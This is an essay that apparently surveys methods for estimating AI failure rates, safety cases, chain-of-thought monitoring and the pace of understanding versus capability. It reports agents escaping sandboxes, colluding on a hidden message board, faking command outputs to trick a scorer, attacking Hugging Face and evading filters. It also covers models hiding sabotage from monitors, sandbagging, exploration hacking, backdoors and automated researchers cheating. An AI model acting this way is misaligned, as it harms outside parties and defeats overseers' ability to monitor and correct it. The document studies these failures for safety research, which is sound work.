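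Aircraft engineers ran into this limit decades ago. For a critical system, they commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating that takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it still takes 34 years. In the classic analysis of the problem, published in 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that testing cannot establish failure rates below about one per ten million hours in any practical amount of time. They also considered extrapolating from the falling number of faults as programmers fix a program, and running several separately written programs side by side, but neither solved the problem.

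Language models are easier to test in that a developer can run millions of conversations at once. But each test needs a realistic situation and a reliable way to judge the answer, and both are hard to produce at that scale. Retraining also creates a new model, and earlier test results do not strictly apply to it.

The rule also assumes that the tests and the later uses come from the same source. Suppose 99% of use resembles the tests and 1% does not, because people find new purposes for the model or attackers invent new tricks. The tests give no information about that 1%, and in the worst case the model fails every time there. The bound on the overall failure rate becomes 0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01, or about 1%, so a billion uses could include 10 million failures. More tests of the same kind would hardly lower this figure, since nearly all of it comes from the untested 1%.

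### Forecasting the worst question

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each test. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was harmful. But a model's answers are partly random, so it may refuse a question 999 times and answer it the next time. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each question gets a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. Even when a thousand questions produce no harmful answers, their elicitation probabilities differ, and the largest ones show how close the model came to failing.

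To extrapolate, they use extreme-value theory, the mathematics of rare extremes such as the worst flood in a century. The sum of many random numbers tends towards a bell curve, and in a similar way the largest of many random numbers tends towards one of three known shapes. Jones and colleagues use the shape called the Gumbel distribution and apply it to a rescaled version of the elicitation probability p:

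score = −ln(−ln p)

With this shape, the highest score to expect among n questions rises linearly with ln n. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended to larger n.

The rule is easier to follow if p is written as 10^−z. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, z then shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the worst question in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts (z = 6) and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 attempts (z = 4). Each tenfold increase multiplies z by two-thirds, so the forecast is:

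| Questions | z | Chance that the worst question succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Small risks also accumulate over many uses. If people ask a million questions that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

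Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models, with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 questions and compared them with results for up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one, which matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

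They also tested for misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average. A multiple-choice answer is a weak guide to what a model would do with real tools. Similarly, most of the tests on dangerous substances defined a harmful answer as one particular sentence, whose probability a computer can calculate directly.

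Forecasts accurate to within a factor of ten are useful when there is no other estimate. But these forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many questions as the test set, and widely used models answer billions of questions a day. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, and they point out that attackers change their questions in response to the model.

The method also needs a trend to extrapolate. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a backdoor that made it misbehave only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. On questions without the trigger, such a model may have almost no chance of misbehaving, so the ten highest scores would give no warning.

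### Estimating failures without examples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate such probabilities from a network's parameters, without having to observe an example. Suppose one unit of a network adds up 100 independent inputs, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and something dangerous happens if the total exceeds 60. The total has a standard deviation of 10, so 60 is six standard deviations above the average, and the bell curve gives a chance of about one in a billion. This calculation requires no samples, whereas a tester would need billions to see the event even a few times.

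This estimate relies on the inputs being independent. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of just 0.01, the total has a standard deviation of 14.1, and 60 is only 4.25 standard deviations from the mean. The chance is then about one in 90,000, more than 10,000 times the first estimate. ARC's method starts by presuming that quantities are independent and corrects the estimate for each relationship it finds. The difficulty is knowing which relationships matter, because every layer of a network creates new ones.

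In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tested several methods for estimating how likely a model is to make a particular rare token its top choice for the next token. They used small language models with one to four layers. To know the right answers, they ran each model on more than four billion inputs and picked tokens that were the top choice between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They then limited each method to about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model.

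One method treats the model's final internal activity as the sum of two independent parts. If the rare token appears only when both parts have unusual values, and each unusual value occurs once in 10,000 runs, then in 65,000 runs each will occur about six times, but the two will probably never occur together. Recombining the parts from different runs turns 65,000 real cases into over four billion artificial ones. Another method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare token more likely, then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs.

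Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did best. That was a mixed result for ARC, because importance sampling still has to find inputs that produce the failure. It would probably miss a backdoor with a long secret trigger, which is where an estimate from structure would be most valuable.

ARC has since made progress on networks with random, untrained parameters. If such a network is wide enough, ARC can estimate its average output with less computation than sampling needs for the same accuracy. Training creates structure that these methods do not yet capture. In January 2026 ARC published a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each as a challenge to other researchers. One of them finds the second-largest of ten numbers using 432 parameters, and nobody had fully explained how it works when ARC published it. Frontier models have up to trillions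 of parameters. ARC's estimates also require a mathematical description of the inputs and of what counts as a catastrophe, so even a complete success would leave distribution shift partly unsolved.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Other researchers would rather have a proof than an estimate. In 2024 David Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, worked with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others to set out a framework called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a mathematical model of the part of the world that the system affects, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

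An AI system that controls an insulin pump might suit this approach. The world model would be a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to food and insulin. The specification would be that blood sugar stays above a dangerously low level. If the verifier could prove this for every meal and starting level the equations allow, the developer would no longer depend on having tested the right meals.

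In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks, with 300 neurons each, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. But a proof holds only under its assumptions. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard fooled image classifiers that a verifier had certified by exploiting rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which the proof had ignored.

Critics doubt that anyone can describe the world in enough detail for larger tasks. The insulin equations might leave out a new drug. A general assistant is much harder to cover, since the harm depends on what people do with its answers, and nobody has equations for that. Dung and Mai note that a formal definition of safety may be so narrow that a system could meet it and still cause a catastrophe, and that a provably safe system may perform too poorly for anyone to use. An incomplete description of the world also misled the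 designers of the Castle Bravo bomb.

Supporters can reply that writing a proof at least requires people to state their assumptions, so others can dispute them. The approach looks most promising for systems such as pumps or power grids, for which engineers already have good equations. Dung and Mai also discuss Bengio's later proposal, Scientist AI, which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its developers would have to train the central parts from scratch in a new way.

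### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a boiler, a language model may be able to recognise when it is being tested. A model with this ability, called evaluation awareness, might behave well only during tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026. The model's system card, which reports its test results, lists evaluation awareness among the limits of OpenAI's alignment tests. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when Astra was set to reason at length.

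If a developer discarded those samples, 10,000 clean tests would shrink to about 5,900, and the bound would rise from 3 failures in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, a small loss. But this calculation assumes that the model recognises tests at random. The tests that matter most are those that offer an obvious chance to misbehave, and they are probably easier to recognise than dull ones. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

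Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. According to Forkast, AISI found that Astra carried out attacks on software suppliers in simulated environments. A model that thinks it is in a game might do things there that it would not do to a real company. Without knowing what the model believed, a tester can't say how much of its behavior this explains.

Testers try to find out by reading the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor, usually another model, can detect bad behaviour from this text and the model's actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors,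 it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra concealed messages in innocent-looking text. It stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

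The last result may mean that Astra behaves better, but a model could also get fewer flags just by writing down fewer incriminating thoughts, at least where the monitor relies on those thoughts. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, raises the possibility that some of the apparent improvements are warning signs. Forkast reports that Astra was easier to monitor than Sol when monitors looked only at actions, which is some evidence for OpenAI's reading that Astra behaves better.

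The cause of the decline is also in dispute. Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, in which a model passes its internal activity through the same layers several times before it writes a word, so it can do more of its reasoning without producing text. The commentary reports OpenAI's claim that this accounts for little or none of the decline, but treats the claim as doubtful. Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that using more of this hidden recurrence could make the chain of thought impossible to monitor.

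Training can have the same effect. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to keep such intentions out of the text and went on cheating. So monitoring the chain of thought is fairly safe, but training a model against what it reveals makes it unreliable as a measure, much as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

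OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. Later in 2026 its leaders proposed that the industry agree on capability limits, and that monitorability be the main condition for passing the first limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories can't easily compare their measurements of this.

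### A safety case built on debate

Tests, forecasts, partial theories and monitors each cover part of the problem. A safety case can combine them into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its writers break the main claim into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence. They also list defeaters, possible facts that would undermine the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain in this form why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

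AISI has published the most detailed attempt to put theory at the centre of such an argument, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). It describes a hypothetical AI agent, somewhat more capable than people, that does research inside an AI company. The paper focuses on the danger of sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It gets a question, runs for about 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper that might take a person one or two weeks. The company then resets the data centre. The developers have trained the agent through debate, with a second model attacking its answers, and they continue that training while it works.

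The case depends on four claims. The table separates the kinds of support Buhl and colleagues propose. Much of this support does not exist yet.

| Claim | Support from theory | Support from experiment | Supported by neither so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent plays the debate game about as well as possible | A proof that good strategies exist which need only realistic amounts of computing | Signs that training has levelled off | That the agent is not holding back good arguments |
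| An agent that plays well is mostly correct | A proof that debate gives nearly the same result as examining every possible argument | Trials of how reliably people judge single steps | That small errors in the steps do not change the conclusion |
| Errors stay rare while the agent is in use | An argument that continued training corrects any drift | Checks that the retraining works as planned | – |
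| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | A calculation of how many errors to expect in a run | – | How many errors sabotage would take, which is a matter of expert judgement |

The largest gap is in the first claim. Training can reward only what a model tries, so a model could keep a habit by deliberately avoiding the alternatives, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody knows how to rule it out reliably. Their ideas for addressing it include using ARC's explanations of network structure, using the measurements of singular learning theory, and continuing to train the opponent while the agent stays fixed. If the agent's reward hardly falls during that extra training, they count that as evidence against exploration hacking.

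Nobody can check the second claim by comparing the agent's answers with the right ones, because debate is meant for questions that people cannot settle by themselves. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure that works through every possible argument and has a judge assess each final step. A proof can show that debate gives the same answers as this procedure, but not that the procedure finds the truth. For example, a debater could use one term in two senses in different parts of the argument, and a judge who sees only the final steps would not notice. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

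They expected the proof of their second claim to come from prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published it, but their proof assumes the stability that the table lists as unsupported. Guan and Hou also had little success training models to debate this way.

The last two claims require a low-stakes setting. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions between retrainings. If no decision can cost more than $1,000 and retraining happens every 100 decisions, at most $100,000 is at risk before a correction. A setting where an agent could release a virus with a single action is not low-stakes, however often the agent is retrained.

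Even in a low-stakes setting, an average error rate can be misleading. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the agent errs in 0.1% of them, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. A run then has one error on average, and if errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But an agent that makes ten errors together once in every 10,000 actions has the same error rate, and about one in ten of its runs would contain enough errors for sabotage. Buhl and colleagues assume the agent uses each error as harmfully as it can. Resetting the data centre should stop errors from accumulating across runs, but they accept that an agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the agent might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

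They say the argument is not strong with current techniques. Its main use so far is to turn a general worry into a list of missing results, some mathematical and some experimental. They also suggest adding arguments based on tests or a model's internals, so that the whole case might be decent even if each part has flaws.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Safety cases moved closer to practice in September 2026. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The danger had arisen before any release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would amount to safety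 cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main measures:

- Developers should clean their training tasks so that cheating does not earn a reward.
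- They should track how often a model recognises tests, and set a level at which training stops.
- Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that training does not teach a model to disguise it.
- Teams should attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model still in training.
- Records of what agents did should go into storage that nobody can alter.

A monitoring system should alert a person on call and be able to pause the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the run should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

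By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access.

Most of these measures came from empirical engineering. They respond to things that went wrong, and none depends on a theorem like those in the AISI sketch. A sandbox can work without a theory of the model inside it, but the guidelines do not show how good each measure has to be before a run is safe enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, did not know whether the plan would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

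### Cases that reassure without protecting

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases from the standpoint of older safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life, from design onwards, to find and reduce hazards. AI researchers have mostly written safety cases to justify a finished system at deployment. OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism by moving the case earlier, into training, but by then the developer has already designed the model and trained it on text.

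A safety case can also become a formality. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the engineers who had recently completed the aircraft's safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise. They had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and missed the hazard that destroyed it. Nancy Leveson has since argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should instead look for ways it could be dangerous. The defeaters in the AISI sketch are one attempt to build this search into a safety case. The vetoes in OpenAI's guidelines have a similar purpose, although the managers who hold them work for the company that wants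 to train the model.

### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. Dung and Mai show how much this depends on the layers failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, they all fail in one case in ten billion. If they always fail in the same cases, the overall failure rate is still 10%.

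Even a small overlap in when the safeguards fail makes the calculation far too optimistic. Suppose the ten safeguards are independent except under one condition, which holds 1% of the time and makes them all fail. The overall failure rate is then just over 1%, a hundred million times the figure for fully independent safeguards. Adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would not help.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including RLHF, debate and interpretability, against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The conditions included sudden jumps in capability, models that only pretend to be aligned, and developers unwilling to accept a loss of performance. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses, but that the techniques vary enough to make some combinations worthwhile. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring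 and containment, which may well fail for other reasons. Still, a model that can recognise tests and control its chain of thought could defeat both alignment tests and a monitor that reads its reasoning, though a locked data centre would be less affected.

In 1986 John Knight and Leveson measured this kind of overlap by having 27 programs written separately to the same specification and running each one on a million test cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Butler and Finelli relied on this result when they rejected the idea of reaching very low failure rates by combining several programs. Engineers cannot assume that failures are independent, and measuring how often all the programs fail together would require the same impossibly long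 test as before.

An AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards faces the same problem. Dung and Mai say researchers should often favour techniques that fail in different ways from the others, even if they fail more often. By that reasoning, a monitor that checks only actions could add more protection than a better chain-of-thought monitor, even if it catches less on its own.

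## Whether development is outpacing understanding

An audit that works on one model can fail on the next, as OpenAI found when Astra's chain of thought revealed less than its predecessor's. Safety therefore depends partly on whether people learn to understand new models as fast as companies build them.

To compare the speed of development with that of understanding, researchers would need a consistent measure of each across generations of models. Capability has several widely accepted measures, but understanding has none. One candidate is the share of a model's behaviour that people can predict before release or explain afterwards, but nobody can calculate it without a complete list of what the model does, and no such list exists. The evidence about understanding is therefore indirect and much weaker than the evidence about capability.

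### Measures of capability

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This time horizon was about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, roughly a 200-fold increase in three years. But a model that fails half the time is not reliable enough for many jobs. METR is also running out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit by the spring of 2026.

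Hard benchmarks also become too easy. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated after 14 months. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar tasks that people can solve, the best score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. On the day of the 62.7% result, Astra also reached 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, so these scores partly measure the tools around a model.

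In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed going back to a simpler measure, a model's loss, which he calls log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed collection of the company's own code, which it had kept out of training. The table shows his figures, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports them, and the typical probability that each loss implies for the correct next token.

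| Model | Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Not yet known |

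In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The steep line covers less than a year of one company's models on one kind of text. The loss on code could also fall quickly just because a developer trained on more code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies use different training data and split text into tokens differently, so their losses are hard to compare. It adds that the measure leaves out gains from later training. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026)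 still thought loss was a much better measure of pace than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

The last column of the table is also evidence about understanding, because Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects new abilities to appear as the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

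### Indicators of understanding

The best-known target comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to Gülen's *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025), Amodei wanted the company to be able to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027.

By the end of 2026 interpretability researchers had better tools, but there was little sign that Anthropic would meet Amodei's target. That summer the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it could not identify a single root cause. It found that one contributing fault, biased reasoning, had become less common across its released models, and it had some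 evidence that changes to training were responsible. Engineers may therefore have reduced a problem they could not fully explain. Even a more successful company would struggle to prove that it had met the target, which refers to "most problems", because it would need to know how many problems remained undiscovered.

Money and staff are easier to count, but they measure effort, not results. The Centre for Future Generations' *We have no science of safe AI* argues that safety research gets only a fraction of the resources that capability research gets, while in nuclear power and pharmaceuticals safety often gets more. It also complains that companies present improvements in capability as progress on safety. This makes any ratio of safety to capability spending doubtful. RLHF, for example, makes models both more useful and less likely to help with crimes, so its cost could be counted as either.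 The UK's £27 million Alignment Project funds outside research, but much of the work happens inside companies that do not publish comparable budgets.

According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in the autumn of 2026, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

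Another rough indicator is how long after a model's release people study it. Qwen3-32B had been public for about 18 months when Cammarata published his estimates about its neurons, and GPT-2 XL for almost seven years. Anthropic, which had the parameters, described features inside Claude 3 Sonnet within three months of releasing it. Most frontier developers keep their parameters secret, so outsiders may never be able to study the most capable models this way. These are only a few examples, and they reflect restricted access as much as slow research.

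Developers themselves admit to large gaps in understanding. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that two days before the release of Astra, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI. It also quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic: "Alignment auditing is starting to get really hard." Hubinger's remark is the stronger evidence because it concerns a specific task he performs that he says has become harder, while Altman's could apply to almost any important new technology. Pachocki also expects current auditing methods to get worse.

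### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested how much people could learn about frontier models after something had gone badly wrong. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what happened next.

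On 8 July one agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately. It set up a message board in a software cache that agents in other sandboxes could reach. Within hours more than 50 agents had posted there and worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail an agent that had clearly cheated, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. Some agents ended their runs to gather information about the scorer for the others. Some found a way to make the record show one command while they ran another, and false outputs of this kind appeared in more than 7% of the transcripts.

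The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. One agent found login credentials for the site and later designed a malicious upload that made the site's server return unrelated files. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In their chains of thought, they most often said they were doing it to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

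According to Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring did not flag what the agents were doing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that three researchers from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the full chains of thought, and the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. This was too much to read, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

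They reconstructed the events and the agents' stated reasons in detail. This evidence makes confusion a less likely explanation than it was in the shutdown experiments, where one extra sentence often changed the models' behaviour. VandeHei and Allen quote an agent that recognised attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

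The study did not explain why training had produced such agents. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to limit it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and almost entirely to the period between 7 and 13 July. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that investigators searching for root causes would have to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain models with parts of the data removed. The Franklin Institute did the equivalent when it burst boilers in a quarry, but a frontier model is much more expensive to rebuild than a boiler.

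### The pauses and the call to slow down

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, by Gioino's count. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

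In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down because AI systems were starting to speed up the development of their successors and the Hugging Face attack had shown what large numbers of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, and that democratic countries jointly limit the pace of development and try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

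In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and attack, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among the things he wants to spend that time on, along with alignment, testing and better-run operations.

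Whether a year or two is enough is disputed. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up safety research. The United States does not lead China by that much, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Nobody has measured how fast understanding is progressing, so neither estimate is based on such a measurement.

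Companies have slowed some of their work since October. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still opposed stopping or pausing development. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Mynavi News adds that the start would be delayed again if the improvements were not good enough by then. Anthropic is also testing a rule against using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after its training ends, though safety research can begin at once. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

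Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, and that the company kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. The waiting periods are short compared with the work they are meant to allow. METR and Redwood published their report on one week of agents' behaviour about six weeks after that week ended, and it did not cover root causes.

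Competition explains some of the caution about longer pauses. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours points out in a podcast that a company pausing for a month today falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all the research by itself, a month's pause might set the company back by several months of progress. Pausing could therefore put a company further behind just as the reasons to pause get stronger.

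### AI systems as safety researchers

The automation that makes a pause difficult could also speed up safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic studied whether models could help alignment keep up with capability in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, such as deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

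Each agent read earlier research and wrote a short paper describing its method before it saw any results. It could then train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions. They shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score was

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

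A model that improves from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gaps closed and takes a root. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps gets 32%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 55%. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the total is zero, so an agent gains little by training the model for a single test.

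The agents found improvements for all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never been told about, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people, averaging two and a half years in safety research, spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%.

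Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored about 2.6 standard deviations above its real quality. The benchmark hidden from the agents makes it unlikely that luck alone explains their result, but it is unknown how much the people were disadvantaged.

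The fixes may also have weakened the models' general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged these abilities, but their samples were so small that a drop of about ten percentage points could go undetected. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell in all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop on its own could be due to chance. If the methods had no real effect and the cases were independent, all ten models would get worse about once in a thousand times, but the cases are not entirely independent.

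Some of the agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had scored the same model again to try to get a better score by chance. In eight cases the agent had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result, but the count includes only the cheating that the monitor detected, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid being caught.

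A second experiment was closer to what companies would need. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts by Sonnet, the Opus model scored 65% in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Another AI conducted and graded the audit conversations, so neither score reflects problems that AI fails to recognize.

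### Which work is easier to automate

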